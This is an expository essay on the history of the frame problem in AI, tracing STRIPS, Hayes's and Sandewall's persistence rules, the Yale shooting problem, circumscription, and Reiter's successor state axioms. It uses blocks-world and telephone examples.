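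Fikes and Nilsson dealt with Raphael's problem of derived facts by having the designer choose a set of *primitive* predicates, which here could be *on* and *free*. An operator's lists have to cover only the primitive facts. If STRIPS deduces *above(A, B)* and stores it, it also records that it derived this fact from *on(A, B)*. Before it uses the derived fact again, it checks whether *on(A, B)* is still in the model. After the move it isn't, so STRIPS ignores *above(A, B)*.

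STRIPS also saves storage by keeping the formulas for all its world models in one place and recording, for each model, only how it differs from the initial one. It uses a version of QA3 as a subroutine to test whether a goal or precondition follows from the formulas in a given model. If the proof fails, STRIPS searches for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, then tries to satisfy that operator's precondition.

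Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS a problem in which a robot has to gather three boxes in one place, and it found a plan with four actions. Green's prover had failed on this version and had solved only a simpler one that needed two actions. In a larger world, with a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch, STRIPS solved three tasks with plans of four to six actions, taking between 66 and 123 seconds. Theorem proving still took up roughly three quarters of that time or more. The plans weren't always good. In the plan for reaching the light switch, the robot was to climb onto a box and off again before pushing it into position.

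STRIPS clearly did better than QA3, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from dropping frame axioms. STRIPS also separated two searches that Green's method had mixed, one for a sequence of actions and one for proofs about a single situation, and no experiment made one change without the other. In their first note on STRIPS, which SRI printed in its 1970 report, Fikes and Nilsson also counted the mixing as a fault, though they considered the frame axioms "even more serious".

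That note also contains a deletion rule that shows how hard it was to edit logical formulas safely. STRIPS was to delete any formula that contained a deleted fact or a more general form of it. The law that no brick rests on two things at once contains *on(u, x)* for any u and x, which is a more general form of *on(A, B)*, so the rule, taken literally, deletes the law on the first move. Fikes and Nilsson avoided this in their worked example by assuming that such a law belonged to every world model. In their retrospective, they called the STRIPS solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and said they had turned to "ad hoc" methods because they were frustrated with logic and needed a planner that worked.

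### Cups, friends and a trip to Boston

Sandewall took up the problem in *An Approach to the Frame Problem, and its Implementation* (1972). He was interested in programs that understand ordinary language, for which delete lists looked much less promising than for a robot in a laboratory. If a cup is on a saucer and someone moves the saucer, the cup moves too, so the list for moving a saucer would have to include the position of the cup, and of the spoon if there is one. Another of his examples was the death of a friend. A death makes many facts about a person false, such as where he works and what he is busy with, and a programmer would have to put all of them on the list of every action that might kill him.

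STRIPS can handle the case of the cup if the programmer chooses the primitive facts well. If the model stores a location for every object, moving the saucer changes the saucer's location and the location of everything on it. If it stores only that the cup is on the saucer and the saucer is on the table, moving the saucer to a shelf changes one fact, and the program can deduce that the cup is on the shelf too. Fikes and Nilsson's test world did not need this solution, because nothing in it ever moves with something else on top. None of its operators stacks one box on another, and the robot can push a box only while standing on the floor.

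STRIPS also had some protection against unlisted changes once Shakey began to act. SRI added a monitor that computed which facts had to be true after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. If a box was not where the plan needed it, the monitor could repeat an earlier step or trigger a new plan. Facts that didn't matter to the plan could be wrong without affecting it.

These answers work for a designer who knows in advance what the robot will do and what it will need to reason about. McCarthy doubted that they extend to common sense in general. In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* he called the STRIPS idea a "rather naive" solution, and said that it works only if people use language in a restricted way. His example of Pat's trip from Palo Alto to Boston, which complicates any division into primary and derived facts, raises the same question about Pat's wife and clothes as about the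 car. On a short visit, Pat probably took some clothes but not all of them, and we can't tell whether the wife went. No choice of primitive facts settles this, because the sentence "Pat went to Boston" does not contain the information. However, STRIPS was not designed to understand such sentences, and MICRO-PLANNER, a programming language from MIT that edited its facts in much the same way, also worked best in small, tidy worlds.

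### Rules that carry facts forward

Hayes wanted to keep the situations and the logic and to replace the frame axioms with what he called a *frame rule*. His proposal relies on causal connection: a fact survives an event if the event is not connected with anything that the fact mentions. For a fact φ and an event e, it amounts to this:

```
φ(s),   e is not connected in s with anything mentioned in φ
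        ⊢   φ(result(e, s))
```

To use the rule on the bricks, one has to describe the connections. It is natural to connect *move(x, y)* with x, anything above x, and nothing else. When A moves from B to C, the facts that B and C are on the table carry over, because they involve only B, C and the table, which are not connected with the move. The fact that A is on B involves A, so the rule does not apply to it, and the effect axiom supplies A's new position.

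The rule can give a wrong result when applied to *free*. Before the move C is free, and *free(C)* seems to mention only C, which is not connected with the move. If we applied the rule, we would conclude that C is still free even though A is now on it. But *free(C)* means that no brick is on C, so it is implicitly about A as well. We can avoid the mistake by applying the rule only to facts about *on* and then working out which bricks are free.

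The advantage over frame axioms is that a programmer describes the connections once for each action rather than once for every pair of action and fluent. If we give the bricks colours, the rule implies without further axioms that B and C keep theirs, but not that A does, since A is connected with the move. We would have to add a frame axiom for A's colour or describe the connections more finely, so that moving a brick is connected with its position but not its colour.

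Hayes thought the rule was only part of a solution, because it presupposes an adequate theory of causal connection and nobody had one. The connections for three bricks are easy to write down, but the telephone example from the 1969 paper requires knowing that looking up a person's number is not connected with where that person is. This is usually true, but it is hard to see what general principle it follows from.

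Sandewall's rule does not need a list of what is unconnected. He added an operator, *Unless*, to the notation of logic. The condition *Unless(X)* is met if X cannot be proved. With the names spelled out, his rule is roughly:

```
has(object, property, s),   Unless(ends(object, property, s))
        ⊢   has(object, property, next(s))
```

An object keeps a property in the next situation unless we can prove that the property ends. For the bricks, we need one law, that when a brick moves, it stops being on whatever it rested on. From this we can prove that A stops being on B, but not that B stops being on the table, so B stays there. Hayes's rule left A's colour open, but under this rule A stays red, because no law implies that a brick stops being red when it moves.

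The program can deduce the endings, so nobody has to list them. For the cup, we can add a law that if one thing is on another and the lower one leaves its place, the upper one leaves that place too. The law also covers spoons, and it applies whether someone carries the saucer or knocks it off the table. Similarly, a law about what ends when a person dies needs to be written only once, whatever the cause of death. In this respect Sandewall's rule already worked like circumscription, a later method of McCarthy's, in which nothing changes except what one can *show* to change. In his 1980 notes, McCarthy contrasted circumscription with STRIPS, where nothing changes except what someone has *said* changes.

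Sandewall's rule also lets new information overturn old conclusions. If the program learns that a child has knocked B to the floor, it can prove that B no longer rests on the table, and the earlier conclusion no longer follows. The rule therefore gives up the extension property. Sandewall did not think he fully understood the operator he was introducing. In some cases, each of two conclusions depended on the absence of a proof of the other, and he left open what a program should conclude.

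## Where the responses disagreed, and what was settled

The proposals of 1969 to 1972 are hard to compare, partly because their authors each meant something slightly different by "frame problem". They also disagreed about whether the situation calculus had caused the difficulty. Sandewall's rule raised the further question of whether ordinary logic could deal with it.

### What the term names

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes complained about the number of conditions they might have to write down. A year later, Raphael defined the frame problem more broadly, as the difficulty of maintaining "an appropriate informational context or 'frame of reference'" at each stage of solving a problem. This definition covers more than axioms, because a planner has to compare several courses of action, each leading to its own imagined world, and Raphael attributed much of the difficulty to keeping track of those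 worlds. He also insisted on a practical solution, comparing the problem to finding a winning move in chess, where a program could in principle try everything but would never finish.

Hayes stayed closer to the 1969 statement. He called the general statements that connect one situation with the next "laws of motion", and took the frame problem to be finding an adequate set of them. Sandewall asked for few axioms and moderate processing time.

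A proposal may reduce the number of axioms to be written without reducing the work of using them, or the reverse. Hayes's frame rule requires fewer axioms, but a prover still has to apply it to each fact after every action. Sandewall's rule also requires fewer axioms, but it adds work because the program has to establish at each step that it cannot prove the fact has ended. STRIPS reduced both the axioms and the work, but only for worlds simple enough for add and delete lists.

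McCarthy gave his own account of the word "frame" in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*. He and Hayes had supposed that the independent aspects of the world might be attached to a frame of reference, as in physics, where a point can move along one coordinate while the others keep their values. McCarthy repeated this explanation in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), a draft for a workshop, and added that "persistence problem" might have been a better name. The 1969 paper does not mention coordinates and compares the frame only to the state vector of a program. Raphael, however, used "frame of reference" to mean the whole body of facts that a program is working with at a given stage.

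McCarthy and Hayes did not use the term "frame axioms". Later authors named the axioms after the frame problem, although the philosopher Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, traced the problem's name to the axioms. He was more careful about how people used the name, reporting that its inventors meant a narrow problem about representation, while others meant the broader problem of planning in real time, which Hayes called "the whole pudding". Dennett knowingly adopted the broader sense, because a solution to the narrow problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere. The broader problem leads easily to the philosophers' question of how a mind finds what is relevant.

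As early as 1977, McCarthy suspected that the frame problem was part of the qualification problem. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, quote his conjecture from that year that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem.

### Whether the notation was to blame

Raphael had blamed the problem on Green's use of terms to represent states, because the program cannot use a formula labelled S0 in S1 until it has proved the formula again. Removing the labels would therefore seem to cure the problem.

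Hayes disagreed, arguing that in any notation, nothing about a later situation follows from an earlier one without some further assumption. If we replace situations with clock times, "B is on the table at nine o'clock" still does not imply that B is there at five past. STRIPS has no such labels in its formulas, but the assumption is built into the part of the program that keeps every formula not on the delete list.

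Even a plain table of states, with no logic in it, has a version of the frame problem. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off. A table for the action of flipping one switch needs an entry for each of the 1,024 possible configurations. The action changes only one bulb, so nearly everything in the table describes bulbs that stay as they were.

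Vo and Foo consider the charge against the situation calculus "ungrounded" as far as logic is concerned, and later practice supports them. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) uses a modal logic in which action operators replace the situation arguments, but its theories still need one axiom for each fluent to determine what persists. Hayes later tried a different notation based on "histories", pieces of space and time with natural boundaries, and according to McCarthy's 1980 notes he may have thought they solved the problem. McCarthy found Hayes's formulations worthwhile but thought they could all be translated back into situations.

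The charge is stronger when it concerns computing time. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot argued in 1986 that the situation calculus is inefficient because it requires so many global situations. When someone moves a brick, the program has to re-establish even the facts about the next room in a new situation. They instead recorded events and the facts that each event starts or ends. Their notation avoids much of this repetition, but it still needs the assumption that a fact lasts until some event ends it.

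### What *Unless* costs

If every notation needs an assumption of persistence, the next question is whether ordinary logic can express that assumption. Sandewall thought that logic needed a new operator to do so, but adding one had serious drawbacks.

In ordinary logic, we can check a proof line by line, because each line follows from certain earlier lines. A step that uses *Unless(X)* requires that X cannot be proved from the premises, and, as with *consistent* in the 1969 paper, no mechanical procedure can always establish that. The extension property also fails, since a new premise may make X provable.

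The deadlock that Sandewall left unresolved can arise from only three premises. For any sentences P, Q and R, they are:

```
P
P ∧ Unless(Q)  →  R
P ∧ Unless(R)  →  Q
```

For example, P might be that someone in the house answered the telephone, Q that Ann did, and R that Bob did. At the start the program can prove neither Q nor R. If it uses the second premise first, it deduces R, which prevents it from using the third. If it uses the third premise first, it deduces Q and can no longer deduce R. Its conclusion therefore depends on the order in which it uses the premises.

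Around 1980, several researchers turned rules of this kind into precisely defined systems. Raymond Reiter developed a logic of defaults, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle a non-monotonic logic, and McCarthy circumscription. In Reiter's system, Sandewall's premises have two acceptable outcomes, one with Q and one with R. A cautious program accepts only what holds in both, which is that Q or R is true. That is sensible in the telephone example, because the premises give no reason to prefer Ann to Bob.

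### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed that a similar deadlock can arise where the right answer is obvious. In their example, a man is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Herzig's chapter formalises the story with McCarthy's circumscription. With f for any fluent and a for any action, the main axioms are:

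```
f(s) ∧ ¬abnormal(f, a, s)  →  f(result(a, s))

loaded(s)  →  abnormal(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬alive(result(shoot, s))
```

By the first axiom, a fluent that is true stays true unless it is abnormal with respect to the action. By the second, shooting with a loaded gun kills the man, and *alive* is then abnormal. Circumscription considers only those interpretations in which the set of abnormalities is as small as possible, meaning that no other interpretation has only some of the same abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in all of the interpretations that remain. There are two kinds:

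| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | loaded, alive | loaded, alive | dead | *alive* ends with the shot |
| Unwanted | loaded, alive | unloaded, alive | alive | *loaded* ends during the wait |

Each outcome has one abnormality, and since the two abnormalities are different, neither outcome's set of abnormalities contains the other's. The assumption of minimal change therefore rules out neither outcome. The program can conclude only that either the man is dead or the gun somehow became unloaded while the person was waiting.

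The unwanted outcome comes from reasoning backwards in time. The second axiom also implies that if the man is alive after the shot, the gun was not loaded before it. The program can therefore assume that he survives and infer that the gun lost its bullets earlier. This cannot happen in STRIPS, because its add and delete lists are instructions, which can't be used to reason backwards. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that if we read such an instruction as an ordinary implication, shooting at a living person could magically unload the gun.

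Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the outcome in which changes happen as late as possible. This works for the original story, because the man dies after the wait. But if the person waits twice and then finds the gun unloaded, Shoham's rule implies that it became unloaded during the second wait, which nothing in the story supports. Andrew Baker got the right answer in 1989 by changing what circumscription holds fixed while it minimises abnormality, but his method needs extra axioms, including some about which situations exist. Vo and Foo conclude from this work that someone has to choose a minimisation policy to suit each domain.

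Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a later consensus that it is better to exclude changes that no action caused than to minimise the number of changes. This deals with the Yale example directly, since waiting does not cause guns to unload.

### One axiom for each fluent

Reiter's *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991) gives a way to exclude uncaused changes in ordinary logic. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, by Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, explains his method with an example about broken objects, and the same steps work for bricks.

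We begin by listing everything that can make *on(x, y)* true or false. Moving x onto y makes it true, and moving x to anything else makes it false. For any action a that is possible in s:

```
a = move(x, y)                 →  on(x, y, result(a, s))

∃z [ a = move(x, z) ∧ z ≠ y ]  →  ¬on(x, y, result(a, s))
```

These are effect axioms, written with a variable for the action. They don't imply anything about painting, or about moving some other brick. Reiter's crucial step is to assume that the list is complete. If x was not on y before the action and is on it afterwards, the action must have been *move(x, y)*. If x was on y and no longer is, someone must have moved x elsewhere:

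```
¬on(x, y, s) ∧ on(x, y, result(a, s))  →  a = move(x, y)

on(x, y, s) ∧ ¬on(x, y, result(a, s))  →  ∃z [ a = move(x, z) ∧ z ≠ y ]
```

One formula, the *successor state axiom* for *on*, combines all four:

```
on(x, y, result(a, s))  ≡
      a = move(x, y)
      ∨ ( on(x, y, s) ∧ ¬∃z [ a = move(x, z) ∧ z ≠ y ] )
```

In English, x is on y after an action if and only if the action put it there, or it was already there and the action did not move it elsewhere. Moving A from B to C does not move B, so B is still on the table. A is no longer on B, because the action moved it to C. Painting A moves nothing, so every brick stays where it was.

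Under another axiom of the same form, a brick is red after an action if and only if the action painted it red, or it was red already and the action did not paint it another colour. So A stays red when it moves, which Hayes's rule had left open. This form of axiom also gives the right result for the Yale story. The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was loaded already and the action did not fire it. Waiting neither loads nor fires the gun, so it is still loaded afterwards and the shot kills the man.

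In the telephone example, which has five actions and eight fluents, eight successor state axioms replace the 40 effect and frame axioms. With 20 actions and 32 fluents, 32 axioms replace 640. Each action also needs an axiom for when it is possible.

Reiter built on several earlier proposals. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (Schubert, 1990) credits Andrew Haas with the idea of stating which actions a given change requires. For instance, if a robot was holding something and no longer is, the robot must have put it down. Edwin Pednault had shown how to generate frame axioms from effect axioms, though separately for each action and fluent. Reiter combined these two ideas.

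The method depends on using a variable for actions, as in "for every action a". McCarthy and Hayes noted in 1969 that their language allowed quantification over strategies, "which have actions as a special case". So they had the notation for a successor state axiom, but they did not use it to assume that a list of causes was complete.

### What the axioms assume

The completeness assumption is strong. Suppose we learn that a child can knock B to the floor. The axiom for *on* does not mention knocking, so it implies that B stays on the table. Adding an effect axiom for knocking produces a contradiction, so someone has to rewrite the axiom for *on*. With Sandewall's rule, the program could withdraw its conclusion. Reiter keeps the extension property by leaving such revisions to the person who writes the axioms.

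Actions with different names also have to be distinct, as do the variables in the ALGOL approach. Otherwise "paint A red" and "move A onto C" might be two names for one action, and we could not prove that painting A leaves it on B.

Bacchus and colleagues add that the method requires that no further effects follow from general laws about single situations, such as the law that if x is on y, then y is not on x. The law that a cup on a saucer is wherever the saucer is causes more trouble. Whoever writes the axioms can list moving the saucer as another cause of change in the cup's location, and Fangzhen Lin and Reiter later worked out how to build some such laws into the axioms. But finding all the indirect effects is not always easy, a difficulty known as the *ramification problem*. Reiter calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's subtitle.

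Under Reiter's axioms, too, an action has its listed effects whenever it is possible. The axioms don't account for an obstacle such as a burnt-down telephone exchange unless someone has included it. Vo and Foo observe that every solution in ordinary logic leaves out the qualification problem in this way, because a program that expects success and then learns of an obstacle has to withdraw a conclusion, which ordinary logic does not allow. These solutions are good evidence that the two problems are separate, as Hayes thought, because they solve the frame problem under stated assumptions without solving the qualification problem. They do not refute the other half of McCarthy's conjecture, that a good solution to the qualification problem would also solve the frame problem.

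### Carrying facts forward

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes a *representational* frame problem, about the effort of specifying what actions leave unchanged, from an *inferential* one, about the effort of computing it. He thinks successor state axioms solve only the first. In his example, a nephew mixes poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. To prove that she dies, a program first has to prove that she was still alive after the mixing, by applying the successor state axiom for *alive* to that action. If ten more actions came between the mixing and the drinking, it would have to apply the axiom ten more times.

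The same problem arose in Green's prover with a brick that stayed put through four moves. Reiter's axioms do make the work more orderly. To find out whether B is on the table after four moves, a program can replace the question with the right-hand side of the axiom, which is about the situation one move earlier. After four replacements, the question is only about S0. This procedure, called *regression*, doesn't process facts irrelevant to the question, so it answers part of Raphael's complaint, but it still takes one step for every action.

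Thielscher describes a version with one axiom for each action. If the program has a complete description of the current situation, the axiom gives all the facts about the next one in a single step. For incomplete descriptions, he represents the state as one term that lists the known facts and has a variable for the rest. An action changes the listed facts and carries the variable over unchanged. This representation is very close to Waldinger's world predicate of 1970, but Thielscher also shows how to derive the axioms mechanically and proves that they are essentially equivalent to Reiter's.

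A general proof can sometimes replace repeating an argument for every step. McDermott had claimed that the frame problem necessarily takes a lot of computation in logic, and McCarthy planned a reply in *The Frame Problem Today*. He used the example that solving the Tower of Hanoi does not change the colours of the discs. The solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves, but nobody needs 1,023 steps to see that the colours stay the same. One can prove once that no move changes a colour, then apply mathematical induction. McCarthy ends the note by asking what the most ambitious theorem of this kind would be.

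An archived 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls the technical problem "largely solved", and recent work treats it that way. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of how programs change their beliefs, reports that current systems typically handle the frame problem with successor state axioms or with update operators that have persistence built in. They use a separate method, belief revision, for what a program learns by sensing or being told. A successor state axiom that lists knocking can handle the change in the world when the child knocks B to the floor. If the program later learns that B was on the floor all along, it has to revise its beliefs about a world that has not changed. Sandewall's *Unless* had covered both cases with a single rule.
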